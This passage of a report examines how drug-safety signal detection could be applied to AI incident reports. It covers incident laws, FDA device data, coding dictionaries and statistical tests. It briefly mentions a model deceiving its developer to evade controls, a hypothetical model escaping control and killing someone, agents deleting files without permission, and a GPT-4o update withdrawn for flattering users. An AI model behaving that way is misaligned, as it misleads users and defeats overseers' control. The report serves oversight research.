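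| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Critical safety incidents | New York State |

A serious incident under the EU law is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of these:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

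Under Article 73 of the EU AI Act, companies have 2 days to report a disruption of infrastructure, 10 days to report a death and 15 days to report other serious incidents. They don't have to report near misses, although the AI Incident Database accepts them.

California's definition is narrower. It covers deaths or injuries caused by loss of control over a model or by theft of its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that clearly raises catastrophic risk, even if nobody has been hurt. Developers have 15 days to report an incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger.

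New York originally planned to require reports about disasters with at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. An amendment replaced that threshold with California's definition.

Article 55 has applied since August 2025 and SB 53 since January 2026. Article 73 was due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 or August 2028 at the latest, depending on the system. Article 73 covers only high-risk systems, so any delay to those rules would in practice delay the reports it requires.

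None of these laws requires authorities to publish the reports, so outsiders can't analyse them. California must issue a yearly summary from 2027, but only of anonymised totals. EU law also doesn't require the authorities that receive the reports to pool them, the way EMA pools drug reports in EudraVigilance.

Publishing AI incident reports wouldn't by itself produce a database like EudraVigilance. EU drug companies must pass on reports of mild side effects as well as serious ones, and the mild ones make up much of the background against which a drug's reports are compared. AI companies would report only the worst events. Authorities could still compare one high-risk system's serious incidents with another's, but restricting drug reports to serious ones can hide a real signal, as it did with pembrolizumab and heart failure. The catastrophic incidents covered by California's rules wouldn't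 need statistical screening. If a model escaped its developer's control and killed someone, investigators would act on that case without waiting for two more.

### Where can users complain?

The EU law lets anyone complain to the authorities about a suspected breach, and Dai and colleagues point to this as a sign that lawmakers want reports from individuals. But a chatbot can give terrible advice without its developer breaking that law. California's emergency office must also accept reports from the public, but only about critical safety incidents. General consumer agencies, such as the US Federal Trade Commission, take complaints about any company, including chatbot developers. They collect these complaints to find fraud and unfair business practices, not to compare how often different AI models fail in a particular way.

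Ordinary complaints about AI exist mostly inside companies, as bug reports and messages to customer support. They are probably valuable. In a study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues, people, not automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. A company could search its own complaints for unusual patterns, but it could compare only its own products.

Several proposals would give outsiders better information about AI failures. Carnegie Mellon University's *Exploring the AI Incident Documentation Practice* (2026), a set of slides for a workshop at the US standards agency NIST, suggests a compulsory federal repository of first-hand reports that officials could investigate, and an anonymous reporting channel for engineers. Wei and Heim surveyed the field in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) and found broad support for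 incident reporting but conflicting ideas about its design and goals.

### AI medical devices in the FDA's reports

Rules for particular industries are older than the AI laws and produce more data. US regulators already require reports on crashes involving automated driving, and the FDA has long required reports on medical devices. A device maker must normally report a death, serious injury or malfunction within 30 days, or within 5 if it must act quickly to protect the public. A malfunction counts if a recurrence would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone, so the rule covers some near misses. These reports go into the FDA's public device database, MAUDE.

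Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, looked up 823 AI devices that the FDA cleared between 2010 and 2023 and found 943 reports. Humira alone has about 700 times as many in the drug database. Two products accounted for 594 of the 943, or 63%: a laboratory machine that identifies microbes (319) and a blood glucose meter with a phone app (275). (The paper also states that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports. Its own table rules this out, since even the top four product categories make up only 82%.)

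With so few products, a single one can make up much of the comparison group. If an analyst compared the glucose meter with all the other AI devices, 319 of the 668 comparison reports would come from the microbe machine. Comparing the glucose meter with meters that don't use AI would make more sense, and MAUDE has the reports to do that.

Many of the 943 reports have little to do with AI. One user of the glucose meter had put in an expired cartridge, and others made similar mistakes. Babic and colleagues stress that the two products may not be worse than others, since their makers may just report more diligently. A heart-monitoring platform had only two reports, but in both it had failed to send emergency alerts to the right people.

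The reports are also less complete than those for medical devices in general:

| Missing information | AI devices | All devices |
|---|---|---|
| Where the event happened | 100% | 90% |
| Whether a health professional reported it | 65% or 73% | 43% |
| Date of the event | 32% | 22% |
| Reporter's occupation | 30% | 13% |

The paper gives 73% for health professionals, but its counts of blank and "no information" entries add up to 65%. The missing dates matter most for signal detection because without them an analyst can't tell whether a problem began after a software update or a news story.

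Some of the completed fields are misleading. The only two reports that record a death concern users of the glucose meter, and in both, the family member who called gave no reason to blame the device. In another case, the maker of a heart test reported an injury after the test missed a patient's disease, but later found that a human analyst had made the mistake.

Babic and colleagues want someone to investigate such cases before companies file the reports. That could do signal detection more harm than good, because early warnings depend on a low threshold for reporting. But coincidences matter more in a small collection. The 943 reports include only two deaths, so two phone calls are enough to make a glucose meter look like the only AI device in the United States linked to deaths.

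Researchers in other countries have even less data. *AI as a Medical Device Adverse Event Reporting in Regulatory Databases* (Kale, Dattani and colleagues, 2024) found usable public data only in the United States, Britain and Australia, and none of the three had a separate reporting process for AI devices. The British data are companies' safety notices, not reports of individual events. The Australian database has no search term for AI, so the team planned to search for "software" and sort the results by hand.

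### Do the reports give warning of recalls?

A recall is a rough sign that a device had a real problem, so it offers a way to check how much the reports reveal. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Companies had recalled 43 of them, typically about 15 months after authorisation. The researchers looked for each device in MAUDE and in safety notices from 18 European countries:

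| Where the device appeared | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| MAUDE and European notices | 16 | 8 (50%) |
| European notices only | 25 | 7 (28%) |
| MAUDE only | 36 | 6 (17%) |
| Neither | 826 | 22 (3%) |

Devices with reports were much more likely to be recalled. But 22 of the 43 recalled devices appeared in neither source, and only 14 appeared in MAUDE. No analysis of MAUDE reports could have flagged the other 29. Probably fewer than 14 could have been flagged before their recall, because the study apparently also counted reports that came after it. The European notices are even weaker evidence, because companies issue them to announce corrective action, which may be the recall itself.

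The study's headline finding is that devices with missing information about clinical studies were more likely to be recalled. Their estimated hazard of recall was 1.39 times that of devices with a clinical study, but the 95% interval (0.84 to 3.52) is also compatible with no difference. The evidence is stronger for devices that combine software with hardware, which had 4.45 times the hazard of software alone (1.92 to 10.66). Problems with how people used a device also seemed to be associated with recalls, although that interval narrowly includes 1.

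Ren and colleagues analysed the time until a recall, and Babic and colleagues mainly counted and read reports. Neither team ran a disproportionality analysis, so their results don't show how well that method would work on AI devices.

### What the device form fails to capture

The FDA designed its reporting system for hardware such as stents and artificial hips, which break in ways that a doctor can often see. An AI device can do harm without breaking. Suppose it estimates that a patient has an 80% chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. That isn't necessarily an error, because one in five such patients should be healthy. But if the device gives 100 patients the same estimate and only 30 are ill, its estimates are far too high. Babic and colleagues conclude that individual reports can't reveal such a problem.

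That conclusion is a little too strong, since drug reports also reveal patterns that no single case could prove. The larger obstacle is that the device rules require reports only of deaths, serious injuries or dangerous malfunctions, so nobody has to report that 70 healthy patients got a worrying result. If doctors had an easy way to report that a device had been wrong about a patient, and used it, some of the pattern would become visible.

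Other failures would be hard to see even then. A tool that works well at a hospital in New York may work worse at one in California because the patients have different illnesses. It may also be less accurate for some groups of patients than for others. Babic and colleagues imagine a skin cancer detector that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, and so raises more false alarms for pale patients. A dermatologist would have to compare two patients with similar moles to notice. The reports rarely describe the setting in enough detail for an analyst to make such comparisons later.

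Doctors may also stop using a bad tool without telling anyone. If an emergency department finds its AI triage software useless, staff will probably ignore it rather than report it to MAUDE. A device can also cause mistakes while working as its makers intended, for example by displaying a risk as log odds, which few people can convert to a percentage in their heads.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers check a device's performance for different groups of patients, and tell the FDA every three months about major changes to its training data or to the conditions in which people use it. The dates of those changes would help analysts interpret a sudden rise in reports. But manufacturers don't always know when a hospital starts using a device on a different kind of patient, so the FDA would still need reports from the people who see it fail.

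## How would AI products and failures have to be coded?

Each cell of the two-by-two table is a count of product and event codes. Before a computer can count complaints that a chatbot invented a source, someone has to decide whether "the bot", "the assistant in my banking app" and a model's official name mean the same product, and whether "it made up a court case" and "fake citation" describe the same event. EMA treats classifying both products and events as a precondition for automated screening, and warns that how finely the categories are divided affects how well the screening works.

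### One complaint, five levels

MedDRA, the medical dictionary that drug regulators share, arranges events in five levels. The example below comes from Oracle's *What are the five levels of the MedDRA dictionary?*, and the March 2021 counts come from *Propensity-Score-Matched Evaluation of Adverse Events Affecting Recovery after COVID-19 Vaccination*.

| Level | Example | Number of terms |
|---|---|---|
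| Lowest level term | Feeling queasy | 83,291 |
| Preferred term | Nausea | 24,820 |
| High level term | Nausea and vomiting symptoms | 1,737 |
| High level group term | Gastrointestinal signs and symptoms | 337 |
| System organ class | Gastrointestinal disorders | 27 |

Regulators usually screen preferred terms, which EMA's guideline describes as a good choice for both sensitivity and precision. But preferred terms can split one problem across two terms. *The Development and Use of Office of New Drugs Custom Medical Queries* (Proestel, Popat and colleagues, 2025) gives a clinical trial example in which one doctor writes "insomnia", another writes "trouble falling asleep", and the complaints are coded as *Insomnia* and *Initial insomnia*.

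In a database of voluntary reports, that split could hide a signal. Suppose a drug has two reports under each term, against an expected 0.2 for each. The information component wouldn't flag either pair, since IC025 is about −0.8 for both. Combining the terms gives four reports against an expected 0.4, and an IC025 of about 0.6, which is high enough to be flagged.

Moving up the hierarchy doesn't always group such terms together. *Lethargy*, *Listless* and *Fatigue* belong to three different organ classes. MedDRA therefore also has standardised queries, which list preferred terms from anywhere in the dictionary that relate to one condition. The FDA has written 104 lists of its own for trial data, most in a narrow and a broad version. The broad list for depression includes crying and apathy.

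Larger groups of terms aren't always better. *How to interact with medical terminologies?* mentions tests in which grouping terms produced more signals but not necessarily earlier ones, perhaps because the groups were too large. EMA's guideline is also cautious, and suggests merging terms so close in meaning that someone reporting a single patient might not know which to choose.

### A signal that depends on the level

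The weight-loss drugs that regulators investigated for suicidal thoughts show how much the level matters. Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the association between GLP-1 receptor agonists and mood disorders*, searched the FDA's reports from 2004 to 2024 at several levels of MedDRA:

| Level | Result for psychiatric events |
|---|---|
| System organ class | ROR of 0.37, far below 1 |
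| High level group terms | One flag, for eating disorders (ROR 1.46) |
| Standardised queries, including suicide and self-harm | No flags |
| Preferred terms | Several flags, including nervousness and fear of eating |

The preferred term "suicidal ideation" was flagged for semaglutide but for none of the other drugs. The grouped results appear to cover the whole drug class, so the flag could have disappeared because the researchers pooled the drugs as well as the terms. The ratio for the organ class is probably low largely because many reports for these drugs describe stomach complaints.

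The result changed again when Zheng and colleagues looked only at people taking the drugs for obesity. In that group, the ROR for suicide-related events was 1.65, with an interval from 1.28 to 2.12. The trials that the FDA analysed showed no such increase, so the coarser categories were probably less misleading in this case, but they would also have hidden a real effect.

### Drug names, report formats and device problems

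Products also need a dictionary, because reports of Ozempic and reports of semaglutide have to be counted as the same drug. Zheng and colleagues searched for both brand and generic names. The main international dictionary, WHODrug, links brand names to active ingredients. Veeva's drug-safety software also supports separate Japanese and Korean dictionaries.

Companies and regulators then exchange the codes in a standard electronic format called E2B(R3), so a company in Japan can send a case to a regulator in Europe without anyone retyping it. The format has separate fields for the patient, the event, test results, each drug and its suspected role, and a written account of the case. The record keeps the reporter's words beside the MedDRA code and the dictionary version, so a later analyst can recode the event. It also keeps a case number that helps analysts find duplicates.

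The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF) has separate codes for a device's malfunction and the patient's injury. Its codes for device problems have 27 top-level categories. Ren and colleagues used these codes for the 903 AI devices in their study of recalls and found software problems recorded for 38 devices, problems with use for 31 and problems with output for 26.

An AI system that misses a tumour could go under any of these three headings, because the software may have a bug, the result is wrong, and the radiologist may have used the system on the wrong kind of scan. Even so, two of the researchers coded safety notices independently and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.80 (0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement).

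### What plays the role of the drug?

When a customer complains about an airline's chatbot, the fault could be in any of several layers. The airline has built an application on another company's language model. It has given the model a system prompt (standing instructions that customers don't see) and probably access to tools such as a booking system.

| Layer | Nearest equivalent in a drug report | Who can usually identify it |
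|---|---|---|
| Application | Brand name | The user |
| Model | Active substance | The company running the application |
| Model version | Batch number | The model's developer |
| System prompt and settings | Dose and formulation | The company running the application |
| Tools and other models | The patient's other drugs | The company running the application, from its logs |

Model versions are only loosely comparable to drug batches, since manufacturers try to make every batch of a drug the same, while developers release a new version of a model because it differs from the last.

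The right layer to count depends on the cause of the failure. If a model invents refund policies wherever companies use it, the analyst needs to group reports by model. If the cause is one airline's system prompt, grouping by model would hide the problem among reports from every other customer of the same developer. A record with a separate field for each layer would let an analyst try both groupings, as Zheng and colleagues did with the levels of MedDRA, but this would produce more chance findings.

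Hundreds of applications may use the same model. If 300 of them each receive one report of a dangerous medical answer, no application has enough reports to be flagged, although together the reports might reveal a serious fault in the model. Applications that share a model are also good comparators for each other, because a difference between them is more likely to come from the prompt, the tools or the users.

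Sidhu and colleagues describe counting harm from one model across many deployments as a problem that is still open. The proposed report forms also differ in the information they collect. The European Commission's template identifies the product by its number in an EU database, its serial or batch number and its software version. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) would add technical documents about the model. The OECD asks more about the setting, such as how autonomously the system acted and whether several systems interacted.

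Version numbers help only if they change when the product does. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The name on the screen stayed the same throughout, so coding complaints by that name would have mixed those about the flattering version with those about the versions before and after it.

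The date of the conversation would distinguish most versions of a product, provided the developer published the dates of its changes. When a developer gives a new version to some users first, it could also attach an identifier to each answer and match it to its own records. Drug regulators have a similar problem with biological medicines, whose properties can shift when the manufacturing process changes, so EU rules ask for the brand name and batch number in reports about them. Splitting reports by version leaves fewer reports for each version, so the record should also keep the broader product name.

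### Five ways to classify an AI failure

The existing schemes for AI incidents classify quite different things. Sidhu and colleagues compare most of them:

| Scheme | What it codes |
|---|---|
| MIT domain taxonomy | The type of risk, in 7 domains and 24 subdomains |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Whether a human or an AI caused the event, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after deployment |
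| CSET AI Harm Framework | Whether the harm is tangible, whether it has happened yet, and its kind, such as injury or financial loss |
| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and the technical cause of the failure |
| OECD common reporting framework | 29 criteria, including the harm, the people affected, the setting and the causes |

The AI Incident Database hosts the MIT, CSET and GMF classification schemes. Sidhu and colleagues see little harm in having several, because studying causes requires different categories from studying injuries.

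For signal detection, though, all five have a gap. MedDRA mainly records what a patient or doctor could observe, such as nausea or a rash. A chatbot user can also see that it invented a court case, or that an agent deleted a folder without asking. Under GMF, coders would record the technical cause, which the user can't know. They can mark a cause as "potential" instead of "known", but an analyst who counted those guesses could end up measuring the coders' theories. The harm taxonomies classify the consequences instead, so an invented court case and a bad investment tip could both be coded as financial loss.

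The categories are also broad. MIT's scheme has 24 subdomains, about as many as MedDRA's 27 organ classes, and Zheng and colleagues saw no psychiatric signal at the organ-class level. An AI dictionary would need something like preferred terms for behaviour, such as "fabricated citation" or "deleted files without permission", and a second field for the resulting harm. The broad schemes could serve as its upper levels.

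It is unclear how completely anyone has applied the existing schemes. Sidhu and colleagues write that none covers the whole AI Incident Database, but Abraham and colleagues describe a language-model tool that had classified all 1,200 incidents under both MIT taxonomies as of October 2025. The two accounts may refer to different sets of labels, because MIT runs a separate tracker that classifies the incidents.

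### Do coders agree?

Measured agreement varies a lot with the question. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how people interrupt AI systems, gives these figures for two coders who worked through a set of incidents:

| Decision | Same answer | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary screen | 91% | 0.47 |
| How the system was stopped | 80% | 0.46 |
| Whether stopping it was feasible | 60% | 0.32 |

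The two measures in the first row seem to conflict because most incidents fell into a single category, with no stop at all. The kappa implies that two coders would have agreed about 83% of the time by chance, which leaves little room to do better. Agreement in the last row is worryingly low on both measures. Feasibility requires a judgement about what might have happened, and a dictionary of AI failures would be better without such categories.

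Language models agree fairly closely with human coders on easier questions. In *What Comes After Harm?* (2025), three people coded 200 incidents from the AIAAIC Repository by what someone had done to repair the harm and who was involved. Their reliability was 93% for the actions and 90% for the people and organisations. GPT-4 Turbo matched the human labels 87% of the time for actions and 79% for people and organisations, and the researchers then used it to code the rest of the 1,060 incidents. GPT-4 Turbo is an old model, so current ones may do better. The test only covered repairs, so agreement on types of failure could be higher or lower.

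A more cautious design has several models code each incident. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), which checks a well-known list of security risks against real incidents, three language models separately sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 categories or "out of scope". The study treats unanimous labels as the most reliable, which is sensible, though models trained on similar text could make the same mistake.

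For a rare failure, wrongly included reports distort the PRR far more than missed ones do, and an overall accuracy figure does not separate the two errors. Suppose invented citations appear in 10% of the reports on one chatbot and 1% of those on its rivals, so the PRR is 10. If coders miss a fifth of these reports for every product, the shares drop to 8% and 0.8% and the PRR is still 10. If they also wrongly put 2% of the unrelated reports in the category, the shares become 9.8% and 2.8%, and the PRR falls to 3.5.

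Coders can also create a false signal if they treat products differently. A language model trained on news stories about one chatbot and self-harm might assign the self-harm code more often when a report names that chatbot. Hiding product names from the coder would reduce this risk. If the database's owner switches to a new coding model, the old reports should be recoded too, or the switch may look like a change in the products.

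### A minimum record

For a drug report to be valid, regulators require only an identifiable patient, an identifiable reporter, a suspected drug and a suspected reaction. Balendran and colleagues propose a much longer list for AI in health care. Besides the patient, the event and the reporter, it covers the system's version, its hardware and software, the steps that processed the data, any other systems that influenced the result, the events leading up to the error and the working environment.

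A patient at home could supply little of that, and a compulsory form with every field would probably put people off. Sidhu and colleagues suggest starting with what the reporter can reasonably know, marking each answer as known, estimated or unknown, and adding technical details in follow-up reports under the same case number. A workable minimum, extending the list from Balendran and colleagues to chatbots and agents, might look like this:

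| Field | Who fills it in |
|---|---|
| Person harmed, and the reporter's role | Reporter |
| Application, and date and time of the event | Reporter |
| What happened and what led up to it, in the reporter's own words | Reporter |
| Model, version, system prompt and tools | Company running the application, with the developer's help |
| Other systems, software or equipment involved | Company or hospital |
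| Codes for the behaviour and the harm, with the dictionary version | Trained coder or language model |
| Case number | Database |

The calculation needs only the product, the event and a way to remove duplicates. Most of the other fields are for the people who later investigate a flag.

Dates need clear definitions. The European Commission's template includes an incident's end date but doesn't define it as either the day someone fixed the system or the day the harm stopped. Privacy is harder to handle because the full conversation is often the best evidence, but it may contain a user's medical history or suicidal thoughts. Balendran and colleagues suggest private databases for sensitive reports and public software platforms such as GitHub for the rest.

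### Failures that nobody has named yet

Signal detection is supposed to find new failures, but a fixed dictionary has no code for a failure that its writers did not anticipate. Coders would scatter the first cases among loosely related categories or put them under "other", where they would not stand out. Sidhu and colleagues point out that most incidents would now fall under "other" in a scheme based on the AI technology of ten years ago, but that constantly revising the scheme would make it hard to compare one year with the next.

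The version of MedDRA released on 1 March 2020 had no terms for COVID-19. *The role of MedDRA in global pharmacovigilance and public health during COVID-19* (O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle, 2025) describes how the dictionary's maintainers added 68 terms on 19 April instead of waiting for the next regular release in September. Some national authorities took longer to adopt them. O'Hare, Ibrahim and Revelle work for the organisation that maintains MedDRA, but seven weeks is quick for an international standard.

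Routine upkeep is also considerable. The newsletter RegIntelHub reports 1,042 approved changes in the March 2026 release. An AI dictionary would need a similar organisation to maintain it, and probably more frequent releases.

Adding terms quickly helps only after someone has recognised the new problem. The maintainers knew about COVID-19 from the news and didn't have to discover it in coded reports. To find a failure that nobody has noticed, software can compare the reporters' own words. It converts each description into a list of numbers, so that similar descriptions get similar numbers, and looks for dense groups. A person then reads a sample from each group and decides whether it describes something new. If users had begun to report that a chatbot was encouraging their delusions, their reports might have formed a group before any dictionary had a term for the problem.

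Clustering software could easily group incident texts by style, or by the product they mention, and miss the failure they have in common. The OWASP study warns that its two sources are written very differently, with the AIAAIC incidents in a journalistic style. Incidents on which the three models disagreed might be a better source of new categories, since some of them may fit no existing one.

A group found in this way also can't be tested fairly on the reports that produced it. If the software forms a group largely from complaints about one chatbot, that chatbot will have a high ratio for the group almost by definition. An analyst should define what belongs in the group, add the group to the dictionary as a provisional term, and calculate the ratio from later reports. This delays the result, but a person can read the original cases in the meantime.

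## Which methods have been proposed or tried for AI reports?

As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have calculated a PRR, ROR, IC or EBGM from AI incidents. Researchers have instead borrowed other parts of drug safety or built methods that need a rough estimate of how many people use a system.

### Algorithmovigilance

Algorithmovigilance, the counterpart of pharmacovigilance for health care algorithms, began with a 2021 commentary by medical informatics specialist Peter Embí on ways to remove bias from algorithms that predict postpartum depression. According to Regenstrief Institute's *Eliminating bias from healthcare AI critical to improve health equity* (2021), Embí argued that testing an algorithm before launch isn't enough because its performance changes with the data, the setting and the people using it.

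Balendran and colleagues turned the idea into five practices: studies after approval, case reports, standard vocabularies, checks on what caused a failure, and published information about known harms. They want this published information to include a table of known failures for every medical AI system, sorted by seriousness and frequency. European drug information lists side effects by frequency in a similar way, calling one "common" if it affects between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 patients. Voluntary reports can't supply such frequencies for either AI or drugs.

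Balendran and colleagues offer no way to calculate which failures stand out among the reports. The statistical tests they mention track a system's error rate or look for changes in its input data, and both require access to the system.

Other proposals also focus on collecting and sorting complaints. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026) suggests adapting Britain's Yellow Card scheme to mental health harms from AI. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) uses language models to sort social media complaints into new categories of harm. Either could supply the counts for a two-by-two table, but neither is a test for unusual counts.

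Studies of AI medical devices come closest to disproportionality analysis, but they mostly count reports or problem codes. *From model failure to system harm* cites a review of 266 reports, of which 16% described actual harm and 4% a near miss. Ren and colleagues counted problem codes in their study of recalls. Kale and colleagues plan to go a little further by comparing how often each type of event occurs across medical specialties, intended uses and countries. This resembles the comparison behind the PRR, but between categories of device instead of individual products.

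### Which users report more than their share?

Dai and colleagues have worked out a statistical test for individual reports in much more detail. Unlike disproportionality analysis, it is used to check whether, for one system and one kind of harm, some group files more reports than its share of the users would explain.

Let μ⁰ be the group's share of users and μ its share of reports. The analyst chooses a factor β and tests two hypotheses against each other:

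H₀: μ < β × μ⁰

H₁: μ > β × μ⁰

If women over 65 are 10% of a bank's loan applicants and file 25% of the complaints, they are over-represented by a factor of 2.5. They may suffer more harm or just be more likely to complain. To separate these explanations, Dai and colleagues define the report-to-incidence ratio, ρ, as the chance that a person files a report divided by the chance that a person suffers the harm. If 4% of applicants suffer the harm and 2% file a report, ρ is 0.5.

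Write ρ_G for the same ratio within the group, and RR for the group's relative risk, meaning its chance of harm divided by the average chance among all users. Bayes' rule then gives

μ / μ⁰ = (ρ_G / ρ) × RR

The analyst has to assume a limit, b, on how far the group's ratio exceeds the average one. If ρ_G is at most b times ρ, and the group is over-represented by at least β, then

RR ≥ β / b

With β at 1.75 and b at 1.25, the group's risk is at least 1.4 times the average. The limit b has much the same role as k, the factor by which selective reporting distorts an ROR. An analyst can't determine either from the reports alone. But once the analyst has chosen b, this method, unlike an ROR, gives a lower limit on an actual relative risk, because it compares the reports with the users instead of with other reports.

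### A test that works like a series of bets

Reports arrive one at a time, and an analyst who runs an ordinary test after each one gives chance many opportunities to produce a false alarm. Dai and colleagues compare three sequential tests that allow for this. The one they favour works like a series of bets against H₀:

1. The analyst starts with an imaginary pot of 1 for each group.
2. Before each report, the analyst bets that it will come from the group. A number λ between 0 and 1 sets the size of the bet.
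3. If the report does come from the group, the analyst multiplies the pot by 1 + λ(1 − βμ⁰). If it doesn't, the analyst multiplies the pot by 1 − λβμ⁰.
4. An algorithm adjusts λ after every report, betting more when earlier bets would have paid off.
5. The analyst flags the group once its pot reaches the number of groups divided by α, the acceptable chance of any false alarm.

With 29 groups and an α of 0.1, a pot has to reach 290 to raise an alarm. If H₀ is true, the bets lose money on average, and by Ville's inequality the chance that the pot ever reaches 290 is at most 1 in 290. The chance of a false alarm across all 29 groups is therefore at most 10%, however often the analyst looks.

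Suppose a group makes up 10% of users, β is 2 and λ stays at 0.5. Each report from the group multiplies the pot by 1.4, and each other report multiplies it by 0.9. If the group files half of all reports, the pot will pass 290 after about 50 reports. If the group files 20%, which is exactly β times its share of users, five typical reports (one from the group and four from others) multiply the pot by 0.92, so it slowly shrinks.

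### Young men and myocarditis

Dai and colleagues tried the test on VAERS reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, taking the reports in the order they arrived. They used 29 groups defined by age and sex, and took each group's share from official vaccination figures. Those figures listed age and sex separately, so they multiplied the two shares to estimate the share of young men. They started with a β of 2, which assumes that no group files mistaken reports at more than twice the average reporting rate.

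| β | Flag for men aged 18–29 | Flag for boys aged 12–17 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 61 reports (23 March 2021) | 241 reports (8 May) |
| 2.5 | 69 reports (28 March) | 259 reports (11 May) |
| 3.0 | 80 reports (5 April) | 302 reports (15 May) |

The first flag comes nearly two months before the CDC's working group described the same pattern on 17 May. When the researchers shuffled the reports into 100 random orders, the test flagged a group within the first 100 reports in about 80 of those orders.

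The comparison with the CDC is too generous to the test, because the researchers set it up in advance to look for myocarditis. They suggest that early case studies could have prompted such a search, but Israel's figures became public only in late April.

A blind search across MedDRA's roughly 25,000 preferred terms, with 29 groups for each, would have required a pot of about 7 million instead of 290. Because the pot grows by multiplication, reaching that takes only about 2.8 times as many reports, or roughly 170. VAERS had that many myocarditis reports by late April or early May, so a blind search might still have been slightly ahead of the CDC.

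All the other flags would have been a bigger problem. People over 75 would be over-represented among reports of death after any vaccine, because they are more likely to die in any given week. Myocarditis reports have the same problem to a lesser degree, because the condition is more common in young men even without a vaccine. The test can show that a group has more than its share of a harm, but someone still has to find out whether the product caused it.

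### Mortgage refusals

The second experiment used American mortgage applications from 2019, in which journalists had found that lenders refused some racial groups more often than white applicants with similar finances. Dai and colleagues took 183,000 refusals by three large lenders and counted a refusal as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt for their income. This measure of discrimination is imperfect because lenders can refuse for other reasons, such as a poor credit history. They defined 115 groups by race, sex and age.

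Nobody had collected complaints about these refusals, so the researchers simulated them. In one version, applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to complain (90%, against 10% of those in the worst position). In another, everyone complained, and in a third the people in the worst position complained most. The table gives the average number of complaints before the betting test first flagged a group, with that group's true relative risk in brackets:

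| β | Healthiest complain most | Everyone complains | Worst-off complain most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 638 (1.70) | 519 (1.65) | 403 (1.65) |
| 1.4 | 1,542 (1.77) | 1,073 (1.72) | 718 (1.68) |
| 1.8 | 16,425 (1.98) | 9,977 (1.89) | 4,629 (1.76) |

The test flagged groups that actually fared worse, even when most complaints came from people whom the lender had good reason to refuse. These complaints made the test flag groups sooner, but the groups it flagged had a slightly smaller disadvantage. In the bottom right cell, the true relative risk is below β, which can happen when b is greater than 1.

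The choice of β matters a great deal. If only 1% of the refused applicants had complained, there would have been about 1,800 complaints, which would typically be enough for a β of 1.4 but far too few for 1.8. Dai and colleagues therefore recommend starting with a low β and raising it, which their test allows without extra false alarms.

The method depends on knowing each group's share of users. American lenders have to publish data on their applicants, but a chatbot's developer may not know its users' race or even their age, and outsiders know less. A developer could more easily define groups by model version, because it knows how much traffic each version handles.

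The test also can't detect harm that affects every group equally. The flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 seems to have been such a case. In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) suggest that OpenAI acted partly because likes and reposts on Twitter made it obvious how many users had the same complaint. A failure that affects few people or doesn't make an entertaining post wouldn't get the same attention. Dai, Raji and colleagues propose permanent reporting systems, which a developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run. They know of no public system of this kind in mainstream use for AI.

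They also cite an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, which found that posts about therapy, companionship and emotional support increased substantially after GPT-4o came out in May 2024. An analyst could have spotted the rise almost as it happened, but without figures on how people were using ChatGPT, nobody could tell how common such use was or what had caused the increase.

### Borrowing the phases of an epidemic

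Two 2026 papers, with three authors in common, try to estimate how much people use AI systems instead of working around the missing numbers. Abraham and colleagues borrow from public health, where officials may declare that an epidemic has entered a new phase although they know their case counts are incomplete. They define six phases for a type of AI harm:

- no evidence that it has occurred
- rare
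- expanding rapidly, with no effective controls
- endemic (persistently common) and unmitigated
- endemic but mitigated
- rare because controls work

The software takes incidents from the AI Incident Database and estimates when each one happened, since news coverage can come months later. It then adjusts for usage and media attention where it can, and assigns each month a phase based on the level and trend of the adjusted data.

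Driverless cars offer a good test, because California makes companies report every collision within ten days and their total mileage every year. Abraham and colleagues compared the official collisions with the database's incidents month by month. The correlation was only 0.12, and allowing for delays of up to six months barely helped. When they assigned phases to the two series separately, the phases matched in 15.3% of months, against 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa was 0.06, so the database revealed almost nothing about the official phase. (The paper counts 85 months in this comparison, but the dates it gives, January 2019 to February 2025, cover only 74.)

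Part of the disagreement is unavoidable, because the database had no incident in 46 of the months, which the rules label "no evidence", while the official series had at least one collision every month. The phases matched in 13 of the other 39 months, which is a better result but still a poor one for deciding policy.

Abraham and colleagues conclude that the model alone is inadequate and that experts should decide the phase with its help. They reasoned through the case themselves rather than convening a panel to test this. They worked out from the news articles in the database that the company Cruise had expanded driverless service in California by June 2022 and stopped after an accident in October 2023. They think these dates match two important shifts in the official data, apparently those in December 2021 and August 2023.

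This is weak evidence for expert panels. The researchers already knew the history of driverless cars, and their own paper charts the official figures. They also acknowledge that their reasoning detected changes in how widely companies used the cars, not in how dangerous the cars were. Collision counts are a poor guide to danger without mileage. Database incidents per million miles seemed to fall, but chance could easily have produced the trend (p = 0.27).

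Their second case, deepfakes, has no official figures to check against. The researchers estimated use from the number of "stars" programmers had given eight deepfake tools on GitHub, with each star losing half its weight every 24 months. They used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for publicity. The number of incidents surged in 2023, but the adjusted series had already jumped in March 2022, and it stayed high for the remaining 43 months.

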